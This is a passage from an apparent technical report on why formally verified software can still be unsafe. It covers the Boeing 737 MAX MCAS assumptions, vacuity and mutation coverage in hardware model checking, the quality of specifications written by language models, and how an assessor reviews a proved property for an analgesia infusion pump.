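| needing hand-written facts about loops | 336 | 10% |
| needing an engineer to finish a proof | 75 | 2.3% |
| assembly routines, tested and not proved | 230 | |

The slides list the assembly routines as 0.65 percent of the total, but the counts give about 6.5 percent, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. About 60 developers used the method after 12 days of training each. Certification authorities accepted the plans.

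Each proof covers one function and assumes that the function's callers meet its preconditions. Airbus checks these preconditions with Astrée, a tool that analyses the complete program, and compiles the code with CompCert so that the proofs carry over to the machine code.

The high-level requirements, however, are still ordinary prose, and people check the contracts against them by reading. The 98.5 percent therefore describes only the last step of the chain. According to the slides, some developers found it harder than expected to write a formal design from informal documents, and some wrote the code before the contract. A contract written afterwards may repeat the code's mistakes, as seL4's specification did with a faulty reply.

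Dassault-Aviation has experimented with proofs for abnormal conditions in the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets. Its engineers stated a few hundred properties, mostly that a value stays within a range, and ran the analysis with wider input ranges than normal flight produces. Abstract interpretation proved about 85 percent of the properties, and other provers handled the rest. The setup took a specialist about a month and saves roughly a month of manual analysis on every later release. Widening the ranges weakens what the proof assumes about the environment, so the proof stays valid when a sensor delivers an implausible value. It shows that the software will not break down on such a value, but not that the aircraft will respond safely.

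### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high.

Boeing had added MCAS to make the MAX handle like its predecessor at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. If the pilots turned it back with their trim switches, MCAS could start again five seconds later. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. On the Lion Air flight, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high.

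Neither accident investigation reported that the MCAS code failed to meet its requirements. A proof that the code met them would probably have succeeded, but it would not have prevented either crash.

The error came earlier, in Boeing's hazard assessment, which classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) safety recommendation report of September 2019, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, counter it with the control column and the trim switches, and follow a memorised procedure if necessary. Boeing tested these assumptions in a simulator by driving the stabiliser to its limit, but it did not simulate the failed sensor that would cause this. A failed sensor also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and sets off warnings that the airspeed and altitude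 readings disagree. The accident crews had to deal with all of this at once.

According to the Indonesian investigators' final report of October 2019, a failure classified as major did not require the more rigorous analyses, such as a fault tree, that trace a hazard back to component failures. A catastrophic classification would have ruled out the single sensor, because certification guidance does not accept a design in which one failure can cause a catastrophe.

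The classification was also sensitive to pilots' reaction time, which nobody could know exactly. A US House of Representatives committee report of September 2020 cites a Boeing document that put the typical reaction time at four seconds. According to the document, the failure would be catastrophic if pilots took more than ten seconds to react. The safety claim rested on an estimate of how quickly someone acts, as with the response time in the RSS formula.

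During development, Boeing also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, so that MCAS would work at low speed. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries, found that the documents submitted to the FAA never evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function. Tracing requirements to hazards works only if changes like this reach the people who assess the hazards.

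Boeing wrote down its assumptions, which the designers of the braking logic at Warsaw may not have done, and pilots tested them. But the testing left out the conditions that made the assumptions false.

How much the pilots' actions contributed is still disputed. The Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS in their 2022 final report. The NTSB agreed about MCAS but replied that the report did not cover the crew's performance adequately. This dispute matters less for judging the specification, because if ordinary trained crews do not reliably respond as assumed, the assumption is false, whoever is at fault.

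The MAX did have one plain software error. Boeing required an alert on every aircraft when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the display software showed the alert only if the airline had bought an optional indicator. Boeing noticed the mistake in 2017, after deliveries had begun, and planned to correct it in a later update. An attempt to prove that the display software met Boeing's requirement would have failed and exposed the error.

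Of the nine contributing factors in the Indonesian report, three concern the design of MCAS and the assumptions behind it, and one is the missing alert. The rest concern manuals and training, maintenance, and the crew's handling of the emergency. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that no deaths had been attributed to faulty implementation of software requirements since 1992. Whether that is still true depends on how much the missing alert mattered. The MCAS requirements do not affect the claim, because it covers only faulty implementation.

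The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the column. These rules are easy to state formally, but the old ones were just as easy to state and would have been no harder to prove.

### Where the errors come from

Engineers often say that dangerous software errors come mainly from requirements. The evidence is older and thinner than the frequency of the claim suggests.

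*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined errors that engineers found while testing the assembled software of two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Lutz counted an error as safety-related if its effects could have been significant or catastrophic, and found 87 such errors for Voyager and 122 for Galileo. The most common sources were differences between the documented requirements and what the system needed to work, and misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the spacecraft.

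These errors had survived earlier testing of the separate parts. Such testing removes many coding mistakes, so requirements errors make up a larger share of those that remain. The sample can help show which errors get past good checks on code, but not how many errors of each kind programmers and engineers make.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, studied accidents and near misses in industrial control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes of the 34 incidents as percentages, from which the numbers of incidents follow:

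| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

If proof had removed every design and implementation error, 29 of the 34 incidents would still have happened. Proof might have prevented a few more if engineers had repeated it after each change. HSE did not select the incidents at random. It chose case studies that show how incidents could have been prevented, and some involve control systems with little or no software. Even with a random sample of 34, the true share of specification errors could lie anywhere from about 29 to 61 percent. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) kept the analysis unchanged from its first edition of 1995, so the figures people still quote are more than thirty years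 old.

Later authors have mostly repeated the conclusion. Moy and Ledinot write that errors in systems already in service tend to be in the requirements, but give no count.

In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski studied a later stage, the requirements that engineers changed on seven spacecraft after launch because something had gone wrong. They were surprised that the earlier requirements had rarely been incorrect. Most of the changes added new requirements, either to handle rare events or to compensate for hardware failures or limitations. The study was small, and spacecraft engineers can keep changing software in flight, which airlines cannot do. But it separates wrong requirements from missing ones, which the other counts combine. Reviewers can find a wrong requirement by reading it or checking it against the others. A missing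 requirement has no text to read or link to follow, so someone has to think of the event it should cover, as Boeing's engineers would have had to think of a failed sensor setting off every warning at once.

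## Vacuous passes and specification coverage in hardware model checking

Programs can sometimes find the gaps left by missing requirements. Chip designers began building such programs in the 1990s, after noticing how little they learned from a successful run of a model checker. A model checker produces a counterexample when a property fails, but most tools stop without further explanation when it passes.

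### Properties that pass because nothing happens

A digital circuit changes state at each tick of a clock, and its signals are wires that carry 0 or 1. Engineers state properties of circuits in temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. This section needs two of them:

AG p: p holds in every state that the circuit can reach
AF p: whatever happens next, p will hold sooner or later

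An arbiter is a circuit that decides which client may use a shared resource, such as the wires between a processor and its memory. The standard example of a property for an arbiter is

AG(req → AF grant)

which means that every request eventually gets a grant. Suppose an engineer sets up the model with one input wrongly fixed, so that no client ever sends a request. The property then passes vacuously, and the model checker reports success even if the arbiter is broken.

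In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM's Haifa laboratory reported that typically 20 percent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They wrote that such passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment (the model of what surrounds the circuit). The figure comes from one laboratory and covers only first runs, before the engineers had corrected anything. The share of vacuous properties in finished specifications should be much lower where engineers check for vacuity.

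Beer's group could check only a limited family of properties. Kupferman and Vardi, in *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking*, extended the check to a much larger logic. Their method makes a property stricter and runs the model checker again. A part of a property has positive polarity if making it true more often makes the property easier to satisfy, and negative polarity if it makes the property harder to satisfy. In the example, "grant" is positive and "req" is negative, because an arbiter that gets more requests has more to do. Replacing a positive part with "false" or a negative part with "true" makes the property as strict as possible. If the stricter property still holds, that part did not affect the original result.

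| Part replaced | Stricter property | Model without requests | Working arbiter with requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "grant" becomes "false" | AG(req → AF false), which means that no request ever occurs | holds, so the pass was vacuous | fails |
| "req" becomes "true" | AG AF grant, which means that grants keep coming regardless of requests | fails | fails |

Testing only the smallest parts of a property is enough, because replacing a larger part gives a property at least as strict as replacing a smaller part within it. The check therefore takes one extra run for each signal in the property.

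When a stricter property such as "no request ever occurs" fails, the counterexample is a run of the circuit that contains a request. Since the original property holds, a grant must follow. Kupferman and Vardi call such a run an interesting witness. An engineer can inspect it after a successful proof and, on seeing a request at cycle 3 and the grant at cycle 900, may realise that "eventually" was too weak.

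IBM's "always" may not hold under the wider definition of vacuity. Some arbiters give each client a turn in a fixed rotation, whether or not it has asked. For such an arbiter AG AF grant holds, so the method reports that "req" is irrelevant, although the arbiter works as its designers intended. The designers might then replace the property with the stricter AG AF grant.

A property can also be vacuous in every possible circuit, and *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* describes how to detect this without a model. Suppose a specification requires that every request eventually gets a grant and that grants keep coming with or without requests. The second requirement implies the first, so requests don't affect what the specification requires, and its author may have intended something else.

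Contradictory assumptions make every property pass, so they need a separate check. FormalCheck, a commercial verification tool from the 1990s, looked for conditions that never occurred and tried replacing the engineer's assumptions with "false".

### Changing the model to test the properties

Every property in a specification can pass non-vacuously even if the specification leaves half the circuit unconstrained. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*, measure coverage by changing the circuit in one place and checking whether any property fails. If none does, the properties do not constrain the circuit there. Engineers call the changed circuit a mutant and say that a property kills the mutant if it fails on it.

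Take an arbiter with two clients, which answers requests in the same clock cycle. Client 1 gets a grant whenever it asks. Client 2 gets one when it asks and client 1 does not. An engineer has proved two properties:

AG(req1 → AF grant1): client 1's requests eventually get a grant
AG(grant1 → req1): client 1 never gets a grant without asking

Both hold, and neither is vacuous. With four combinations of requests and two grant signals, there are eight places where a grant can be flipped.

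| Requests | Correct grant | Client 1's grant flipped | Client 2's grant flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | fails, client 1 gets a grant without asking | both properties still hold |
| client 2 only | client 2 | fails, client 1 gets a grant without asking | both properties still hold |
| client 1 only | client 1 | fails, client 1 may wait for ever | both properties still hold |
| both | client 1 | fails, client 1 may wait for ever | both properties still hold |

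Coverage is four out of eight. Guided by the surviving mutants, the engineer adds AG ¬(grant1 ∧ grant2), which forbids granting both clients at once (¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and"). This kills the mutants in the last two rows and raises coverage to six out of eight. But all three properties would still hold if client 2's grant were stuck at 0, so the specification accepts an arbiter that never serves client 2.

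The obvious remedy is AG(req2 → AF grant2), but this property fails on the original arbiter because client 2 waits forever if client 1 asks in every cycle. The engineer found this design fault by asking why a mutant had survived. Chockler and colleagues expect such faults because the designer often writes the specification too, so behaviour missing from the specification has probably escaped the designer's attention as well.

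Chockler and colleagues do not flip the inputs, because the environment chooses them and the circuit must work for every value. They flip a signal in one state at a time or fix it at 0 or 1 in every state. For each signal, fixing takes two runs, while flipping takes one run per state. A circuit with 40 one-bit registers has about a trillion states, so they propose algorithms that handle many states at once or share work between similar mutants.

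Their paper also shows that a coverage measure can be badly designed. Under one earlier algorithm, a formula that is true of every circuit, and so constrains nothing, counted as covering some of the states. Another measure gave full coverage only to specifications that determined the circuit's behaviour completely. Specifications are supposed to leave designers some freedom, so full coverage by that measure is not a sensible target.

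Low coverage can also mean that the circuit contains redundant logic. Someone has to decide which explanation applies to each survivor, and *Attention-based Coverage Metrics* cites the typically overwhelming number of survivors as one reason industrial tools had only partially adopted these checks.

### Finding the parts that a proof used

A model checker can also report which parts of the model it needed for a proof. In *Specification quality metrics based on mutation and inductive incremental model checking*, Todorov, Taha and Boulanger describe a method that finds an inductive validity core, a minimal set of model elements from which the property still follows. Todorov worked for the carmaker PSA, which needed for certification to know how well the properties covered its models. Aviation engineers similarly measure which parts of the code their requirements-based tests exercised.

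In the arbiter, client 2 gets no grant when client 1 makes a request, and otherwise client 2's grant equals its request. The proof that the two clients never hold grants at the same time uses only the first part of this rule. No proof uses the second part, so an engineer learns from a single report that no property requires the arbiter to serve client 2.

The result depends on how finely the tool divides the model. If the tool treats the whole rule as one element, that element appears in the core and counts as covered. A cruder measure, the cone of influence, counts everything that could affect the signals in a property. For the same property, the cone includes both requests and both grants, which suggests complete coverage.

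One proof core can replace many mutation runs, because no change confined to an element the proof did not use can make the property fail. But a property may have several proofs that use different elements, so an element in one core may be absent from another. An element inside a core can also have surviving mutants, because a change may preserve what the proof needed.

Chip companies combine these results with older measures from simulation. *On Verification Coverage Metrics in Formal Verification and Speeding Verification Closure* describes exporting them in a standard format that different vendors' tools can share, so a team can see which parts of a design its properties do not check.

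### Hazards outside the model

Vacuity and coverage checks compare the properties with the model, so they cannot find a hazard that is in neither. For example, a faulty client might keep using the shared wires after its grant has ended. The arbiter model includes requests and grants but not how clients use the wires. No change to the model represents that client, so even complete coverage would not reveal the hazard.

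The spoiler rule on the Warsaw aircraft had 16 combinations of inputs. If an engineer wrote a property for each one, flipping the output for any combination would make a property fail, so coverage would be 100 percent. The combination in which flight 2904 spent nine seconds would be covered by a property requiring the spoilers to stay down.

Properties can have high coverage and still encode a mistake in the circuit. If someone writes properties by describing what the circuit does, those properties will fail on nearly every mutant, because every mutant behaves differently from the circuit. They will also hold if the circuit is wrong, as happened with the seL4 kernel, whose specification included a faulty reply. This matters more now that language models write properties and can read the circuit's code as they write.

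### Hardware assertions written by language models

In hardware design, an assertion is a property written into the verification code. A language model can produce many assertions quickly, and a model checker can prove many of them. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) warn in *AssertLLM2* that proven assertions "may still be trivial, vacuous, or weak". They also object to earlier benchmarks that gave the language model a correct circuit to work from, because nobody has one while a design is still being verified.

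The benchmark has 83 designs, each with 20 versions containing one injected fault. The language model receives a written specification, and in one of two settings it also receives a version of the circuit with five faults. The correct circuit is used only for scoring, so copying the code's behaviour earns no credit where the code is wrong.

Measured fault detection rates vary widely. *AssertGen* (2025) reports that assertions written with its method detected 31 percent of injected faults in a controller for I²C (a simple serial connection), 23 percent in a small processor, and 15 percent in a circuit for SHA3 (a cryptographic function). On the I²C controller, two earlier methods each detected less than 2 percent. The test excluded the largest module because the run would have taken more than 120 hours. The paper adds that assertions usually target a few important properties and don't need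 high detection rates. That is reasonable for assertions that supplement other tests, but not for assertions that are the main evidence of correctness.

Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026) got much higher kill rates in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*. They had GPT 5.4 write assertions, injected 20 faults per round, and returned the surviving mutants to the language model whenever the assertions killed fewer than 85 percent. Six of their seven designs reached 90 to 100 percent. SHA3 and a small processor reached 100 percent in the first round, so feedback about survivors can't explain those results. The language model may have done better because it could see the circuit's code. The two studies also chose their own faults and may have used different versions of SHA3.

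Detecting all 20 faults in a sample this small is compatible with missing up to about 14 percent of such faults, if the sample was random. The reasoning is the same as for CompCert's clean runs.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also looked at why some mutants survive. In two designs, the surviving mutants changed only delay annotations, which the tool ignores. In another, a mutant changed an inactive branch of the code. No assertion could kill these mutants, because they left the checked circuit unchanged.

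The score for the seventh design, a memory controller, stopped improving at 36.8 percent. Its mutants changed timing settings, and the proof explored only 500 clock cycles, too few for some of the changes to have a visible effect. Krishnamurthy and colleagues count these mutants among those that no assertion can kill, and conclude that a low score does not necessarily mean weak assertions. But memory chips depend on correct timing, so a wrong setting might well lose data in a real system. An assessor should read the low score as evidence of a limit in the proof, which leaves that part of the controller unchecked.

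*Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs* (2026), a study of RISC-V processors, required assertions that would fail when a circuit had a bug. The researchers could not reproduce the results of published assertion generators, because most of the machine-written assertions either failed or passed "without any trend", so they used hand-written ones instead.

### Specifications of programs written by language models

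Software researchers now use mutants in the same way. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) makes small changes to a correct program, such as swapping "and" with "or" or replacing 0 with 1, to find inputs on which a faulty program behaves differently. A specification that accepts the faulty behaviour is too weak.

Sorting the surviving mutants takes human time. *MutDafny* (2025) generated 118,458 mutants of 794 programs written for the verifier Dafny, some of them by language models. On average, the specifications killed 82 percent of a program's mutants. One person then spent eight hours sorting 284 survivors and found that 77 revealed weak specifications, 157 behaved exactly like the original program, and 50 remained unclear. At that speed, sorting the 11,035 survivors in methods that state a required result would take about 310 hours, and more than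 half of that time might be spent on mutants that don't change the program's behavior.

Trivial specifications seem to be rare. *Re:Form* (2025) sorted 115 failed outputs of a small language model trained to write Dafny. Four had trivial specifications and 60 had weak ones, which required less than the correct specification but often passed the verifier. The other 51 could not be proved. A weak specification is harder to notice than a trivial one because it still constrains the program. In *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025), human annotators judged 12 of 20 machine-written specifications incomplete.

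*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports better results. It compared machine-written Lean specifications for 189 short programming problems with specifications prepared by people. It found that 150 were logically equivalent to the human-prepared versions and only three were incorrect. Others were stricter than necessary or followed a different reading of a vague description.

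Comparisons like this are only as reliable as the reference specifications. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) found 80 flawed references in a Lean benchmark, 48 of them caused by mistakes in using Lean. A common one was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". The rule "if the list is empty, return 0" then becomes "the list is empty and the result is 0", which no program can satisfy for a non-empty list. The specifications written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, mostly erred in the opposite direction, by omitting constraints. Guidance reduced these omissions from ten per run to two.

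The rates are much lower for planning tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The paper calls specification the bottleneck in verifying AI agents. However, the figures come from one benchmark, and the paper rates the certainty of most of the field's main claims as very low.

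Some projects now exclude specifications that perform badly against mutants. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether language models can fix real software with machine-checked proofs, accepts a set of specifications only if the set rejects at least 80 percent of its mutants. The published sets rejected 25,163 of 25,457 mutants, or 98.8 percent. The paper reports 99.17 percent, apparently because it leaves out mutants with no clear result. Neither figure measures how often people or language models write good specifications, because weak sets had already been excluded.

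*P3* (2026) gives equal weight to the share of mutants rejected and to a score from a language model that checks for trivial, duplicated or unrelated specifications. A specification that rejected no mutants could therefore still score 50 percent if the language model rated it highly.

Mutants are good at exposing missing constraints, but they cannot show that a specification follows a wrong reading of the task, which accounted for 21 of the 80 flawed references in the Lean benchmark. Suppose someone asks for the largest gap between neighbouring numbers in a list, and a language model reads this as the largest gap between any two numbers. If it writes both the program and the specification from that reading, the proof will succeed and the specification may reject every mutant. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests specifications against inputs that people devised to break wrong solutions in programming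 contests. These inputs can expose the misreading because the people who wrote them understood the original task.

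## How an assessor can judge whether a specification is adequate

Mutants can show where a specification leaves a model unconstrained, but someone still has to compare the specification with the hazards, often an assessor who did not write the proof and could not easily redo it. The assessor can leave the logic to the proof checker and concentrate on what the theorem means, which hazards it does not rule out, what it assumes and which machine it describes, because the checker cannot check these.

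In a hospital, for example, a patient-controlled analgesia pump feeds a painkiller such as morphine into a vein at a low, steady basal rate and gives an extra dose, called a bolus, when the patient presses a button. Too much can stop the patient's breathing, and too little leaves the patient in pain. Suppose a manufacturer has proved that its pump delivers "no more than D units in any hour", and a doctor has set D to 10 milligrams of morphine.

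### Reading the theorem and its axioms

In the proof assistant, the property might read

u(t) − u(t − 60 minutes) ≤ D for every time t

where u(t) is the total drug delivered by time t. The assessor has to look up how the proof defines each symbol. The software can't observe drug entering a vein, so u(t) is a calculation. It multiplies the number of motor turns by the volume per turn and by the concentration that a nurse typed in.

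A proof could also use a weaker definition of "any hour", with a counter that restarts at the beginning of each clock hour. The pump could then give 10 mg at 1:59 and another 10 mg at 2:00. The formula above rules this out because it covers every 60-minute stretch, but a brochure could describe both versions in the same words.

The assessor also uses the proof tool to list the axioms the proof relies on. The Lean command that exposed the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem produces such a list. For the pump, one axiom might be that the motor driver reports the correct number of turns.

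### Matching hazards to properties

Requirements for such pumps are public because researchers published a full set of development documents for an open-source pump at the request of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus* (Vašíček, Arias and colleagues, 2024) quotes some of these requirements. When the patient presses the button, the pump must deliver a prescribed volume, never faster than its maximum flow rate. It must wait at least a prescribed interval between these boluses. It must refuse a bolus that would exceed the drug library's hard limit on volume over a period, then slow to a trickle that keeps the needle from clotting. A poster from the University of Pennsylvania (2012) adds an alarm for an empty reservoir.

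Setting the hazards against the proved property and these rules gives the following table:

| What happens | Does the hourly limit exclude it? | Published rule that helps |
|---|---|---|
| the patient presses the button 15 times in an hour, for 1 mg each time | yes | minimum interval, hard limit |
| 10 mg enters the vein within a minute | no | maximum flow rate |
| the pump gives 10 mg every hour, 240 mg in a day | no | hard limit, if the library sets one for longer periods |
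| the syringe holds 5 mg per millilitre but the nurse entered 1 | no, the patient can get 50 mg an hour | none of these |
| the doctor sets D too high for a frail patient | no | hard limit, if it suits that patient |
| drug runs out by gravity while the motor is still | no | none of these |
| the pump delivers nothing | no | bolus on request, empty-reservoir alarm |

The hourly limit does not rule out any underdose, because a pump that never delivers anything satisfies it. Some published properties have the same weakness. *Towards Realizability Checking* formalises a rule that the flow is zero in two of the pump's nine modes and states another, that the flow never exceeds the trickle rate after a severe hazard. A controller that always commanded zero flow would satisfy both.

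Real pumps also have limits that the proved property doesn't include. Training material from HealthTrust (2022) lists a lockout interval and separate one-hour and four-hour limits. If the four-hour limit were 30 mg, a pump that gave 10 mg an hour would exceed it in the fourth hour while still satisfying the theorem.

Adding rules can create conflicts. Taken literally, "every press delivers a bolus" contradicts the minimum interval if a patient presses twice in a minute. Tools can check whether any program could obey a set of requirements for every possible input, a property called realizability. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) reports such a check on the six parts of a generic pump's controller. Five passed, and the other contained a subtly incorrect requirement.

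Vašíček and colleagues searched the open-source pump's requirements for ways they could allow an overdose. They described the requirements as events and quantities that change over time, adding as few design decisions as possible, and had a solver search for circumstances that break a safety property. The solver found a violation that could lead to an overdose, and the people who wrote the requirements confirmed it. The check didn't involve code or proofs about code, so an assessor could ask for one like it before development starts.

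### Assumptions, evidence and monitors

For each assumption the assessor asks two things: what evidence supports it, and what would reveal its failure while the pump is running. The answers for the pump might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| each motor turn pushes out the stated volume | bench tests with worn pumps and every syringe size | a sensor that measures the flow |
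| the syringe holds the concentration entered | pharmacy records | a barcode scan that must match the entry |
| the pump remembers the last hour's doses | tests that cut the power during treatment | a check of the stored record at every start |
| nobody gives the patient another opioid | ward prescribing records | a sensor for breathing |

Suppose one syringe in 10,000 has the wrong strength. A hospital that loads 30 syringes a day will load about one wrong syringe a year. A barcode check that catches 99 in 100 of them would reduce that to about one every 90 years.

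*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) includes a pump model with a different property, that the pump gives no medicine after a power failure. This holds if the nurse plugs the pump in, runs the treatment and then unplugs it, but fails if someone unplugs the pump during treatment, an ordinary accident on a ward.

A cautious response to one failed assumption can cause another hazard. A pump that loses its record could act as if it had just given the full 10 mg. This protects against an overdose but leaves the patient without pain relief for up to an hour.

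### How well people judge formal specifications

An assessor who reads a formula and finds it reasonable may well be wrong. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 adults, 13 of whom rated themselves familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases. In each case they saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a rule in signal temporal logic, a relative of the logic used for circuits, and decided whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win. They could answer that every such plan would win, that a losing plan could also obey the rule, or that no plan could obey it.

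Participants judged the rules correctly 45 percent of the time on average. Half the rules were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50 percent. Rewriting the formulas in English or as decision trees made no significant difference. Participants did worst on rules that permitted a losing plan, the kind of error an assessor most needs to catch. Those familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher but were just as confident when they were wrong.

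Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers claiming that people can interpret formal specifications. None had tested the claim on anyone outside the author team. Siu and colleagues' own experiment used an unfamiliar game, and most participants had no relevant training, so its score is a poor estimate of how professional assessors would do.

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) gave questions about linear temporal logic to people with training, namely university students taking a logic course and 29 researchers. When translating formulas into English, the students got 23 to 24 percent wrong and the researchers 15 percent. When writing formulas from English, the students got 47 percent wrong and the researchers 28 percent.

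Two of the mistakes would matter for a pump. In this logic, "x until y" implies that y will happen, so a formula for "the pump stays at the trickle rate until a nurse clears the alarm" also states that a nurse will clear it. Half the students in one round missed this. The most common error in writing formulas is leaving out "always". Without it, "if there is an alarm, the flow is at most the trickle rate" applies only to the moment when the pump starts.

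Recent evidence about machine-written properties is similar. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers read short functions, each with a statement about its result. They recognised 74 percent of the correct statements but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, with about the same confidence. Plain-language explanations did not help overall. Explanations that left out part of the statement made people less accurate than exact explanations did, and more confident than no explanation did.

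If three reviewers each caught 49 percent of the errors independently, together they would catch 87 percent. But nearly everyone misses some errors. For one function, which returns the elements shared by two lists, only 10 percent of the participants spotted the wrong statement. Three independent reviewers at that rate would catch it 27 percent of the time.

This study counted a statement as "incorrect" if it rejected some correct result. It measured separately whether statements accepted too much, using ratings of how completely they described the function. These ratings were only weakly related to the number of bugs the statements could detect (a rank correlation of 0.18), so high ratings from users are weak evidence that a specification is adequate. *SpecSyn* (2026) reports that people rated its machine-written specifications about as highly as the reference versions, but this does not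 establish that they were as strict.

### Testing the specification on examples

Concrete cases seem to help people find errors. Kaufman and Murali's team also asked ten programmers to think aloud, and in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged a statement wrong, they had worked through an input on which it failed. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people example behaviour alongside a specification and having them choose between several specifications instead of approving one. They also suggest training people to look for broken rules, as auditors do. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, a standard teaching method, but their title, *Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)*, indicates that it did not solve the problem.

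For the pump, the assessor can write each known overdose or underdose as a list of times and doses and have a computer check whether the list satisfies the property. For the incident with the wrong syringe, the assessor writes two lists. The list from the pump's record shows 10 mg in the hour and passes, while the list of what reached the patient shows 50 mg and fails. Comparing them reveals the assumption about concentration.

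An assessor also needs to test whether the specification allows good treatment. Suppose a doctor orders a starting dose of 6 mg, a basal rate of 1 mg an hour and boluses of 1 mg at least six minutes apart. The patient presses the button after 6, 12 and 18 minutes and gets a bolus each time. At 24 minutes the total is 9.4 mg, so another bolus would exceed the 10 mg hourly limit. The patient must wait another 36 minutes, until the starting dose is an hour old. A clinician has to decide whether refusing the bolus is sensible caution or whether the specification would leave the patient underdosed.

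An assessor can draw further tests from a list of the device's uses. *Open PCA Pump Requirements* (2020) includes priming the pump, flushing it and resuming after a stop. Priming pushes fluid through the tube before treatment, and if the tube is already attached to the patient, the patient receives the drug in that fluid. The assessor should find out whether u(t) includes this drug and whether the last hour's total carries over after a stop.

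### Using AI to compare a specification with its requirement

A reader who knows what a formula is supposed to mean tends to see that meaning in it. To avoid this, *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to translate the formal text into English without seeing the original requirement. Another model compares the translation with the requirement and reports any difference.

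In one example, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array, but the formal contract removed the last. The blind translation described a result containing "all elements except the last one", and comparing this with the requirement revealed the mismatch. In all 182 defective examples in the Dafny part of the benchmark, programs that satisfied the wrong contract passed verification.

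The benchmark has 3,234 pairs of requirement and formal text in four languages. The score averages the share of faithful texts accepted and the share of defective ones rejected. A single language model that saw both texts scored 80 to 84 percent, and the two-step method scored 88 to 93. Giving the single model the same guidance about harmless rewrites raised its score to 83 to 89. Most of the two-step method's remaining advantage came from accepting more faithful texts. For Lean, it rejected 88 percent of defective texts and the guided single model rejected 96, so an assessor who fears missed errors more than false alarms might prefer the guided single model for that language.

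The defects were also mostly artificial changes to textbook programs and competition problems. For the pump, the method would compare "the recorded total in any 60 minutes is at most D" with the requirement the assessor supplies. It should report a difference if that requirement is "the pump must not overdose the patient". If the assessor instead supplies "no more than D units in any hour", the method would probably report a match, because the hazard is missing from both texts.

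An assessor can also do this without AI by having an engineer who hasn't read the requirements translate the formulas. Amster and colleagues found that including the requirement in the translating model's input lowered the score by 0.8 to 3.0 points.

### Coverage, configuration and a search for failures

The assessor should ask the developers for vacuity and coverage results and read the surviving mutants, which are altered versions of the design that still satisfy every specified property. A pump that ignores the patient's button still satisfies the hourly limit, so it survives, which shows that no property requires pain relief.

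The proof must also apply to the software version and settings of the pump on the ward. If the developers proved version 3.2 and the hospital runs 3.4, the assessor needs a proof for 3.4. A pump refuses to exceed a hard limit but lets a nurse override a soft one, so a theorem about D protects the patient only if D is a hard limit. The FDA suggests that hospitals standardise the concentrations of high-risk drugs and consider reviewing the limits in their drug libraries. The assessor can ask who approves changes to these settings and whether the proof holds for every value they may approve.

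Finally, someone should pay for a search of what the proof doesn't cover, since most of the faults that outsiders found in verified software were there. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025) traces design errors in infusion pumps to small displays and limited input controls. The search should therefore include nurses, who could program the pump under realistic pressure while testers look for wrong entries. If 3,000 such trials produced no dangerous entry, the rate of dangerous entries would be below about one in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence, provided that the trials resembled ordinary use.

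### Recording doubts in a safety case

An assessor needs somewhere to record the hazards and assumptions that remain. The FDA guidance for pump manufacturers includes a section on the safety assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the device is safe enough for its use. The case covers the whole pump system, which according to FDA's *Assurance Case Report* includes the fluid pathway from the drug reservoir onwards. A proof about software can therefore support only part of the argument.

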